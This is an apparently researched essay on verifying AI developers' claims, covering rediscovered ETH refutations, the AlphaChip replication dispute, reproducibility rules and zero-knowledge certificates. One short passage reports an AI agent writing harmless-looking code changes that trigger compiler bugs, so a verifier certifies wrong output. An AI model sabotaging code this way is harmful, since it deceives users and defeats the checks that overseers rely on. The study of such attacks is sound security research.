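The exact bound matters even though nobody will run the algorithm. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point to a weaker hypothesis that remains plausible. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). The exponent in OpenAI's bound shrinks relative to n far too slowly to contradict this hypothesis, so researchers can save many old hardness results in a weaker form. If OpenAI had announced only that its algorithm was "subexponential", nobody else could have known which results could be saved.

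### What independent rediscovery adds

Two competing companies' proofs that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false are better evidence than one, provided that they don't share a mistake. If each proof had a 10% chance of a fatal error and the errors were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But if both relied on a lemma with a 5% chance of being false, that chance would be at least 5%, however many more proofs used the same lemma.

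The two refutations differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence. Anthropic's method turns the problem into a sum over a network in which every node is connected to every other, and repeatedly merges groups of nodes. Majdoddin proves a limit on a class of algorithms that contains Anthropic's, and finds that OpenAI's lies outside the class. Both refutations use sparsification to break up problems with too many clauses, but this shared dependence is a small risk because the technique is decades old and well tested.

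The formal proofs are less independent of the models that wrote them. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote its Lean proof and other copies of those models reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. As with Meta's textbook translations, this kind of review is weak evidence that the formal statement is right.

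Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified OpenAI's proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast". Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams had agreed to work with OpenAI to check and study the proof. By 28 November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). They say the main ideas of the construction are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalize them.

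The people who wrote these later proofs already knew the answer and could read how OpenAI had reached it, so the proofs are not independent discoveries. They are still excellent evidence that ETH is false, and in one respect better than Anthropic's refutation, because a short proof is much easier to check. Pass's work on matrix multiplication is similar. It starts from one of OpenAI's lemmas, but proves a general version of it and replaces the most abstract part of the argument with an explicit construction.

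Rediscovery is much weaker evidence about how the first result was produced. Anthropic's success makes it more plausible that OpenAI's model could refute ETH, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI's staff helped. If both companies had announced the refutation but withheld their proofs, even their agreement would have been far weaker evidence against ETH, because nobody could have checked whether the two arguments differed.

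## Speed and quality figures measured inside the developer

Showing that one program is 40% faster than another on a real computer requires a measurement, unlike finding the exponent of matrix multiplication, which a proof can settle.

Suppose a developer's new program sorts a set of records in 60 seconds and the old one takes 100. The developer reports a 40% time saving. But an engineer who spends a day adjusting the old program's settings might get it down to 66 seconds, which would shrink the saving to 9%. On other records or a different processor, the old program might even be faster. The figure therefore depends on the baseline (the program used for comparison), the test data, the hardware and how much each program was tuned. If the developer chooses all of these and keeps the details private, outsiders can't tell how much of the 40% comes from the new program.

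### Google's chip layouts

The longest dispute over a figure of this kind concerns the layout of computer chips. Engineers divide a chip into blocks and place macros, which are large components such as memory, within each block. Small logic cells, which are far more numerous, go between the macros. A good layout keeps the wires short and lets every signal arrive on time.

In June 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. It described a Google system that learns to lay out chips by trial and error, an approach called reinforcement learning. The system places the large components, called macros, on a grid one at a time, and a standard routine then spreads out the small cells. The system receives a score based on estimated wire length and on how crowded the components and wires are, adjusts itself and starts again. Before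 working on a new block, it practises on others, a step called pre-training. The researchers claimed that in under six hours the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

The main evidence was a table of results for five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. Which method did best depends on the measure. In the layouts from Google's method, the latest signal was less late than in the human engineers' layouts on all five blocks, but the total lateness of all signals was greater on three. On one of those three, it was 170 nanoseconds against the engineers' 98, which is hard to call "comparable". RePlAce, an academic program that uses no machine learning, produced shorter wires than Google's method on three blocks.

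Nobody outside Google could repeat the test, because Google did not release the blocks. It released other parts over several years:

- In January 2022 it published source code for the learning method, with one test design, a public processor called Ariane. Two components, which calculate the score and place the small cells, came only as compiled programs that people can't read.
- In 2024 it released a pre-trained model, but not the 20 TPU blocks the model had practised on. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* also gave the method its present name, AlphaChip.
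- By February 2025 the published code included scripts for pre-training.

### Two rounds of replication

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the two hidden components and tried the method on public designs. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compares it with human experts, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, along with some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck. In most test cases, both the human experts and simulated annealing did better than Google's method.

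In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that Cheng and colleagues hadn't tested Google's method. They said that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. They also said that the tests used 26 processes to collect experience where Google used 512, and 8 graphics processors where Google used 16, that training was stopped too early, and that the test chips used older manufacturing technology. Goldie and colleagues also complained that they couldn't rerun the tests without circuit files they had requested more than ten times and not received.

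The last complaint is fair, and awkward for a replication. The complaint about pre-training is weaker, because Google had not released a pre-trained model by 2023 and had stated in its instructions for Ariane that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with these objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of review, starts from Google's pre-trained model, uses 256 collecting processes and doubles the recommended training. These are the lengths of wire, in metres, for three designs in an open 7-nanometre technology:

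| Design | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | RePlAce | Commercial software | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

The only result in the table that AlphaChip beat was the human expert's on the smallest design. It did better on timing, with less total lateness than simulated annealing in six of nine combinations of design and technology, but annealing had shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On one version of BlackParrot, it ran for 64 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the commercial software, and used about 24 times as much computing as annealing, by Cheng and colleagues' estimate.

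They still had only 8 graphics processors and half as many collecting processes as Google. If this handicapped AlphaChip, their run should have scored worse on Ariane than the 0.787 Google had published, where lower is better. It scored 0.761, and annealing scored 0.750.

### How a true figure can mislead

The retest also shows how much room a developer has to choose a flattering number. On BlackParrot in an older technology, AlphaChip scored 0.970 and the human expert scored 1.263, where lower is better, so a developer could truthfully announce a 23% improvement. But after the software had routed all the wires, AlphaChip's layout needed 28% more wire than the human's. The score is only a quick estimate that the system can calculate during training. Goldie and colleagues correctly answer that such estimates are often only weakly related to the final goal in machine learning, but that is also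 a reason to report the final measurements.

Results can also vary by chance from run to run. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design and got total lateness from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Results differed even between runs with the same random seed, which is supposed to make a run repeatable. A developer who published only the best run would report about a sixth of the worst run's lateness. Wire length varied by only about 4%, and the worst of ten annealing runs had shorter wires than the best of these nine, so chance doesn't explain annealing's advantage in wire length.

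The baseline can also improve. The San Diego team raised its own annealing program's score by up to 26%, using a quarter of the processors, after adding a technique from 1994 that periodically copies the best of several parallel searches and drops the rest. A new method that had beaten the earlier version by 20% could have lost to the later one.

### Markov's critique and *Nature*'s investigation

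Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, also criticized the original evidence. The six-hour figure excluded pre-training, which took 48 hours on 20 blocks. The original paper did not give the number, sizes or shapes of the macros in each TPU block, or say how experienced the human engineers were and how long they had worked. Markov also relied on an unpublished study by a second Google team with access to the internal code. On 17 older public circuits, Google's method did roughly 20% worse on estimated wire length.

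Those objections are serious, but Markov was not neutral. Goldie and colleagues point out that he did not disclose in the article that he had co-written the unpublished study, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They add that a Google committee had found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. The article's publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), has since added a notice that it is investigating the disclosures.

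Two tests have also weakened Markov's technical argument that Google quietly benefited from starting positions supplied by commercial software. Those positions improved key measures by 7–10% in the 2023 replication. But Goldie and colleagues saw no loss of quality when they removed them on a TPU block, and the San Diego retest found no benefit from them either. Markov also alleged cherry-picking and other misconduct, which Google's researchers deny.

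*Nature* added a note in September 2023 warning that people had questioned the performance claims. It also withdrew an accompanying commentary, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported. The commentary's author, Andrew Kahng, had helped create RePlAce and was by then one of the replicators. A year later *Nature* published an addendum by Google's researchers and removed the note. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as writing privately that there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* did not publish its reasons, so readers have to take the outcome of the investigation on trust, much as they do Google's figures.

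### What remains untested

Google's best evidence is an internal study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The study was well designed because it was blind and used final measurements. But Google chose the blocks and ran the study, and Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' licences kept them from publishing the full comparison.

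Google also used AlphaChip layouts in products, including 10 blocks of one TPU generation, 15 of the next and 25 of the one after. Markov suggested that companies sometimes use their own inferior tools out of loyalty. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and they are probably right that Google wouldn't knowingly accept bad layouts. But production use shows only that the layouts were good enough, not that annealing with the same computing budget would have done worse.

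As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no one outside Google who had published a reproduction of the *Nature* claims. In 2026, Google had still not published head-to-head results on the standard public benchmarks. The public tests are good evidence against the broad claim that AlphaChip beats established methods. They can't show whether it beat Google's engineers on Google's blocks in 2020, because only Google has those blocks.

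### AlphaEvolve's savings

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, the system behind the 48-multiplication scheme, had also saved Google computing power. The largest saving came from a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine with spare memory but no free processors can't take another job, so the memory goes to waste.

Google published the rule for choosing which machine gets a job. Each machine is scored as −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of its free processing power that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes, a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125 and scores −4.875. The job therefore goes to the first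 machine, whose remaining processors and memory stay in balance.

Anyone can try this rule on the data-centre job records that Google has published for researchers, and could show that it is sensible. But an outsider could not confirm Google's claim that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources, because that figure depends on Google's current jobs, its machines and the rule it used before.

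Outsiders can test the other figures to different degrees:

| Reported gain | What a full check needs |
|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, Google's language model, runs 23% faster on average | Both versions of the routine, the matrix sizes and Google's TPUs |
| Gemini's total training time falls by 1% | Google's training system |
| FlashAttention, a widely used routine for language models, runs up to 32.5% faster | The modified code, the settings and the same type of graphics processor |

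Readers can at least check whether the 23% speedup and the 1% cut in total training time are consistent, though this would catch only gross exaggeration. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. To cut total training time by 1%, it must have taken up about 5% of that time, which is plausible.

Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that a claimed gain from AI also needs a counterfactual, so outsiders would have to know what the same researchers could have achieved with the same resources but without the AI. For the data-centre rule, that means knowing how much Google's engineers could have saved by spending the same time improving the old rule. Even an accurate 0.7% figure would not show this.

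### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Google DeepMind's claims about AlphaDev, another system based on reinforcement learning, were much easier to check. AlphaDev searched for short sequences of processor instructions that sort a few numbers. The results went into the standard C++ library of LLVM, a free set of programming tools, and Google DeepMind described them in *Nature* in June 2023.

One of AlphaDev's discoveries is a sequence that saves an instruction when sorting A, B and C. It works because a routine that has already put B and C in order, so that B is at most C, can find the smallest of the three by comparing only A and B.

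If a routine for sorting five numbers only compares and moves its inputs, a computer can easily check that it is correct by trying all 541 possible orders, counting ties. The developer claimed that the new library code was up to 70% faster for sequences of five items but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000. Anyone could download both versions and time them on their own data.

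Programmers could also examine the baseline and write competing routines without access to AlphaDev. The old code contained branches, points where the processor has to predict which instruction comes next, and the new code avoided them. Avoiding branches was already a known way to speed up sorting, so it may account for much of the 70%. Within weeks, Cassio Neri published a routine for sorting three numbers under the title *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

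### What the reproducibility rules demand

Many computer science conferences invite authors to submit their code and data to a separate committee, which tries to run them. This is called artifact review, and the ACM awards badges for the results. One badge means the files are in a public archive. Others mean reviewers found the files complete and working, or good enough for others to build on. Two more mean another team has obtained the results, either with the authors' files ("reproduced") or without them ("replicated"). The numbers don't have to match exactly, but any differences must be too small to change the paper's main claims.

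A paper can earn the badge for working files without making them public, as long as the reviewers get them, so a company could have an algorithm checked in confidence. The badge would not confirm a speed figure, though, unless the reviewers also repeated the measurement.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, uses a checklist instead. Authors state whether they have released code and data, how they chose settings, how much results vary between runs and what computing they used. They also state whether the whole project took more computing than the reported experiments, for instance because some runs failed. Authors may answer "no" and explain why, and reviewers are not supposed to reject a paper just for lacking code, so a paper can be accepted with some of this information still missing.

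When NeurIPS introduced its first checklist and a code policy in 2019, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three quarters. Sharing code doesn't guarantee that it works. In 2025 Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers. They dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware, and those eight are the most like an in-house measurement. They fully reproduced six of the other 22 and partly reproduced five. The success rate, full or partial, was 86% for papers that shared both code and data and 33% for those that shared only data, though the sample is small.

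### When the data has to stay private

A company with good reasons to keep a chip design or its customers' jobs secret can still publish results on public test problems. The chip researcher Patrick Madden argued in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that public benchmarks would have let Google compare its method openly while keeping its TPU designs private. But public benchmarks may not resemble the private problem. Goldie and colleagues point out that fully open chip designs typically use much older technology than Google's. A developer can also tune its system to a familiar benchmark or accidentally include the benchmark in the training data.

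Alternatively, a third party could run the test on private data. The journalist Halper quotes Markov contrasting AlphaChip with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which proved accurate in an open competition. The organisers withhold the measured shapes until every team has submitted its predictions. For chip layouts, an independent laboratory could run AlphaChip and its rivals on TPU blocks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the comparison. Outsiders would have to trust the laboratory and the choice of blocks, but not the developer's measurements. Outsiders can also supply data for the developer to test. Google engineers ran their internal version of the method on the San Diego team's designs, but such a test works only if the developer reports the results whatever they are.

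Either kind of test needs a baseline that both sides agree on in advance, including the exact version of each rival program, who tunes it and for how long, the computing budget, the number of runs and the final measure. Google's researchers did part of this before their *Nature* paper by consulting Kahng about the right settings for RePlAce. But they didn't agree on the annealing program with anyone who wanted it to win, and most of the later argument was about how good that program should have been.

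## Proving that a result exists without revealing it

A developer that keeps a proof or a program private usually has to ask outsiders to trust its own staff or an independent laboratory. Cryptography can replace some of that trust by letting the developer show that it had a certain document on a certain day, or that it has a valid proof of a theorem, without revealing the document or the proof.

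### Hash commitments

In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that they were an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force", the law of springs. He could then show that he had known the law in 1676, without having revealed it to his rivals until then.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The most common one, SHA-256, produces a hash of 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the file produces an obviously different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash without guessing the contents. If a developer publishes the hash of a proof today and the proof itself next year, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the file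 has not changed.

The date is only as reliable as the record of publication. A company can backdate a page on its own website, so it should post the hash somewhere it doesn't control. If the file contains only a short secret, such as a whole number below a million, a rival can hash all the candidates and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

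A hash commitment shows that the developer had a file by the date it posted the hash, but only once the developer releases the file. It doesn't show whether the file is correct, since the hash of a flawed proof looks like the hash of a sound one. A developer could also commit to both a proof and a disproof of the same conjecture, then release only the one that turned out to be right. To rule this out, the developer has to state what each file contains when it posts the hash.

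Commitments would be useful when a company announces a hundred theorems and releases the papers two weeks later. Hashes posted with the announcement would let readers confirm that the papers were finished by then and that nobody had repaired them since.

### The three-colouring protocol

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described an example that two people could carry out with paper and envelopes.

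Alice has a network of dots joined by 100 lines. She says she can colour the dots with three colours so that every line joins dots of different colours. Such a colouring can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Bob wants proof, but Alice doesn't want to show him the colouring.

1. Alice shuffles the colours at random. For example, she may turn all the red dots blue, the blue ones green and the green ones red. The colouring is still valid.
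2. She writes each dot's new colour on a card and seals it in an envelope with the dot's number on it. On a computer, she would publish a hash of each colour with its own random string.
3. Bob picks one of the 100 lines at random.
4. Alice opens the envelopes for the two dots on that line, and Bob checks that the colours differ.
5. They throw the envelopes away and start again with a new shuffle.

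If Alice has no valid colouring, at least one line must have the same colour at both ends, whatever she puts in the envelopes. Bob has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking such a line, so she survives a round with probability at most 0.99. Her chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For 2,000 rounds, it is at most about two in a billion.

Bob learns nothing about the colouring, because each round shows him only two different colours in random order. Alice shuffles the colours between rounds, so seeing dot 7 as red in one round and green in the next tells him nothing. He could have made up an equally convincing record by himself.

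Alice must seal the envelopes before Bob chooses. If she already knew his choice, she could put different colours in the two envelopes he would open. Freivalds's test for matrix products has the same weakness if the service knows the random column beforehand.

### From coloured dots to proofs and programs

The same protocol works for any claim that a computer can check efficiently given the right evidence, because the check can be rewritten as a colouring puzzle.

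Three dots, T, F and B, joined in a triangle must have three different colours. Any other dot joined to B must then have the colour of T or F, so it can stand for "true" or "false". If two such dots are also joined to each other, they must have opposite values, which gives the logical operation "not". Slightly larger patterns give "and" and "or".

A computer that checks a proof performs a long series of these operations, so a big enough network can represent the whole check. Some dots stand for the contents of the proof and can be true or false. The dot for the final verdict is joined to F and B, so it must be true, meaning "accept". The network then has a valid colouring exactly when some proof of the chosen length passes the check. Anyone who has the proof can work out the colouring.

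This method would be far too slow for a real proof, because the network would need dots for every operation. Modern systems instead turn the computation into equations and test them at random points, which can produce a certificate of a few hundred bytes.

Non-interactive proofs don't need a verifier to ask questions. The prover generates the "random" questions by hashing its own commitments, a method known as the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. A cheating prover can't predict the questions, but it can keep trying new commitments in private until it gets questions it can answer. With a chance of about 0.00004 per attempt, it would succeed after about 23,000 attempts on average. Designers therefore aim for a chance of around 1 in 2¹²⁸ per attempt, which would take about 8,800 rounds of the colouring protocol.

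Developers can avoid writing the equations themselves by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a simulated processor that produces a certificate for any ordinary program it runs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the sum. If the sum is 5, anyone can confirm that the program ran correctly, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The secret input can also be a proof, if the program is a proof checker, or an algorithm, if the program runs tests.

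### Lean proofs in zero knowledge

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first system of this kind for Lean. Its certificate shows that a secret proof of a public theorem passes Lean's type checking, the test that the kernel normally performs. zkPi handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib, each within 4.5 minutes.

zkPi covers only part of Lean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT, note that it leaves out quotient types, which group related objects together. This is a serious gap, because Mathlib uses them to build the real numbers.

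Wang and colleagues took a simpler route and ran the independent Lean kernel nanoda almost unchanged inside a popular zkVM named SP1. This covers all of Lean, but it is very slow:

| Theorem | Ordinary check | Certificate without secrecy | Zero-knowledge certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not not not A" implies "not A" | 0.0012 seconds | 12 seconds | 909 seconds |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 0.0023 seconds | 105 seconds | 1,144 seconds |
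| n + m = m + n | 0.0026 seconds | 120 seconds | 957 seconds |

The certificate is about 4 kilobytes and takes about 0.3 seconds to check. Producing it takes 15 to 19 minutes, most of which is spent on the final step, which adds the secrecy. That step takes about as long for a hard theorem as for an easy one, but the earlier step takes longer for larger proofs.

For n + m = m + n, that earlier step took about 46,000 times as long as the ordinary check. At the same ratio, the Riemann hypothesis proof that nanoda checked in 28 minutes would take about two and a half years. This is a very rough guess. The ratio could be lower for long proofs, and SP1 can split a long computation across many machines. But the exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, so memory could be as big an obstacle as time. A company with a large data centre may be able to do this for a proof with millions of lines, but these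 tests are far too small to show that.

Ix is a project to build zero-knowledge certificates for Lean. Its developers want to fit the check of all of Mathlib, which they put at around 2 million lines, into a certificate of about 1 kilobyte. They also point out that one common type of certificate takes up 256 bytes, which is shorter than the 262-character note in which Fermat said the margin was too narrow for the proof of his last theorem. When they wrote this, they were still waiting for a complete Lean proof of the theorem. Anthropic's model has since produced one, but Ix is still "pre-alpha" and its developers warn people not to use it for anything yet.

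### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a way for a quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources. Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he found the improvement himself around June 2025, so this was not an AI discovery. But a developer whose AI found an attack on widely used cryptography would face the same choice about what to publish.

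Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic curves. A user's private key is a number k, and the public key is the sum of k copies of a fixed point on the curve. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work back from the public key to k. A large enough quantum computer could do it with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built a quantum computer that large.

How large the quantum computer must be depends on its circuit, the list of operations it carries out. The main requirements are the number of qubits, which serve as its memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two circuits. One needs at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The lowest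 previously published gate count was about 200 million, for a circuit with roughly twice as many qubits as these.

Google's team had published earlier attacks in full. This time they worried that a detailed design would help attackers, because replacing the cryptography in use will be slow, but they still wanted defenders to know how few resources an attack could require. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that unsupported estimates could damage public confidence in cryptocurrencies. So the team published a hash of each circuit and a zero-knowledge proof about it.

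They proved a narrower claim than the one they announced. For the design with fewer qubits, they proved that they have a circuit with the published hash that uses at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates on average and 17 million operations in total. The circuit correctly adds points on Bitcoin's curve for 9,024 test inputs.

The program inside SP1 reads the secret circuit, computes its hash and generates test inputs from the circuit's bytes. It then simulates the circuit on every input and counts the operations. If an answer is wrong or a count is over the limit, the program stops without producing a certificate. An ordinary computer can run this simulation because the circuit uses only a restricted set of quantum operations.

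Generating the tests from the circuit stops the developer from choosing easy ones. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. An error rate of 1% or less hardly matters, because the attack would still fail at most 1% of the time.

Readers can work out how many gates and qubits the full attack needs themselves. It takes 28 additions, and each needs another 196,608 gates to look up numbers in a table. That gives 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, and 16 extra qubits bring the total to 1,191. Both figures are within the announced limits. Babbush and colleagues also estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could find a key in about nine minutes, but that estimate depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the zero-knowledge proof doesn't cover.

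A later version of the paper gave new hashes because the team had changed which form of the circuit file it hashed. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are identical, but outsiders can't confirm that from the hashes alone.

### A forged certificate

The announcement impressed some experts more than others. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, counted it as one of the week's two big news items. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google* (2026), a discussion on a post-quantum cryptography forum, Marcel Tiepelt found the numbers "not so surprising" in light of earlier work, and Marin Ivezic stressed that anyone could verify the claims without seeing the circuits.

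Two weeks later Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a certificate for an even better circuit, with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates at all. Google's verification software accepted it, although Ryan had no such circuit. He had exploited two bugs in the program that Google ran inside SP1:

- The program didn't check that every operation in the secret file was of a known type. Ryan found an invalid type that still performed a Toffoli gate but skipped the line that counted it. His circuit really used about 6 million.
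- A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. The simulator let Ryan use the same qubit for all three. A 1 then flips to 0 and a 0 stays 0, so the gate erases the qubit. Real quantum gates have to be reversible and can't do this.

Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says they don't affect Google's scientific claims. Ryan could find them only because Google had published the checking program. Any expert could have spotted the illegal gates in Ryan's circuit if he had published it, but the certificate hid them.

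A bug in a Lean checker would be just as dangerous. Gopinathan could trace Kumar's bogus Collatz disproof to a kernel bug because the file was public. If Kumar had published only a zero-knowledge certificate from the flawed kernel, the certificate would have been valid, and outsiders would have had no file to examine.

The compiler is another weak point. People read a program's source code, but the certificate covers the machine instructions the compiler makes from it. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, collected 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 of them could make a program in SP1 give a wrong output, which SP1 would certify. The bugs rarely affect existing programs by accident. But for about $40 per project, an AI agent wrote harmless-looking changes that triggered a known bug in 11 of 20 projects. In one image editor, the change made the program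 return the original photo as the darkened version.

The proof system itself can also fail. Tan and colleagues describe how the payment service Payy lost around $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026. Payy's own part of the system was correct, but the software beneath it had a bug.

Outsiders can reduce these risks by writing the checking program themselves, or at least by reviewing it and building it with an up-to-date compiler. They should then confirm that the certificate is for the program they built. As with any Lean proof, they also need to check that the public statement means what the developer announced.

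### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June 2026, two months after Google announced its secret design, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave a complete design that uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney says Schrottenloher worked out the key ideas from papers Google's team had already published. One of those papers, from four months before the announcement, explained how to save space in multiplication, the step that uses the most resources.

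AI agents later helped to improve on the result. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their agents tried to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was about 1.5 billion, compared with about 3 billion from the published limits for Google's low-gate circuit. The contest set a slightly easier task, in which one of the two points is ordinary data, but a version adapted for the full attack needed only 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates per addition.

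*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) points out that outsiders can compare their circuits only with the upper limits that Google published. Google's secret circuits may be better than those limits, so it is hard to say exactly how far the contest got ahead of Google.

Gidney no longer thinks that zero-knowledge proofs are a good way to share research like this, and concludes, "We should just publish openly." He argues that announcing a secret draws many more people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals also learn whom to threaten. His argument is persuasive for a technique that builds on public work. A method from an AI model might stay secret for longer if nobody else were close to finding it, but the developer can't count on that. OpenAI and Anthropic found separate refutations of the exponential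 time hypothesis within days of each other.

Ryan's objection is about time limits on secrecy. Security researchers normally publish the details of a flaw only after users have had time to install a fix. A zero-knowledge proof can show people that they urgently need to act, but defenders and other researchers still need the details eventually.

### Where zero-knowledge proofs could help

A zero-knowledge proof is most useful for supporting a claim that a result is true. If a developer can't yet publish a formal proof, a zero-knowledge certificate that the proof passes a trusted Lean checker is much better evidence than a statement from the developer's staff. Such a certificate could also help someone sell a proof, because the buyer could confirm that the proof exists before paying.

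Zero-knowledge proofs also work for some performance claims. Google could prove its gate counts because a program can count gates in a simulation. A claim that new code runs 23% faster on a particular chip can't be proved this way, because the running time depends on hardware that the zkVM doesn't simulate.

A certificate doesn't help anyone understand the result. Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean were almost unreadable, but mathematicians could at least start looking for the ideas in them. With only a certificate, they couldn't learn the method, use it on other problems or tell whether it came from someone else's paper.

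## How the result was found, and how many attempts failed

A correct proof looks the same whoever found it, so anyone checking a claim about where it came from needs records of the work. At first, only the developer has those records.

A claim about how a result was found has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, but people use it to predict how the model will do on their own problems without help from the developer's staff. Suppose a company announces that its model, working alone, has solved a problem open for 40 years. Any of the answers below about how it did so would make the announcement less impressive without affecting the proof.

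| Question for the developer | An answer that would change the claim |
|---|---|
| What did the prompt contain? | A suggestion to adapt a particular method from 2019, which was the hard part |
| What did people do along the way? | A mathematician read six drafts and told the model which one to pursue |
| What tools did the model have? | A web search, which turned up the solution in an old thesis |
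| How much computing did it use? | Thousands of copies ran for a week |
| Who chose the problem, and why? | Staff chose it because they already suspected a short proof |
| How many other problems did the model try? | 999, all without success |
| Could the answer have been in its training data? | Yes, in a journal article from 1987 |

Even a few words of a prompt can be informative. In July 2026, Anthropic used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and Willison quoted a prompt that included the words "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that somebody had already told the model not to look for easy results.

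### Ten successes and an unknown number of failures

Two companies could each publish ten correct proofs and mention no failures, even if one gave its model ten problems and the other gave its model 1,000.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs published | 10 | 10 |
| Problems tried | 10 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 100% | 1% |
| Cost of each attempt | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total spending per proof | $2,000 | $200,000 |

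Readers see only the first row. Both companies can truthfully say that their model found each proof for $2,000. But someone with a new problem of the same kind should expect A's model to solve it and B's model to fail. Ten successes in ten tries give 95% confidence that A's success rate on such problems is above 74%.

The attempt count also affects how much to trust unchecked proofs. Suppose one failed attempt in a hundred produces a wrong proof that looks right. Company A had no failures, so all the proofs it publishes are correct. Company B had 990 failures, so it would publish about ten wrong proofs along with its ten correct ones.

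Repeated runs on the same problem count as attempts too. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five runs. If the developer reports only the best run, readers will think the model is much more reliable than it is.

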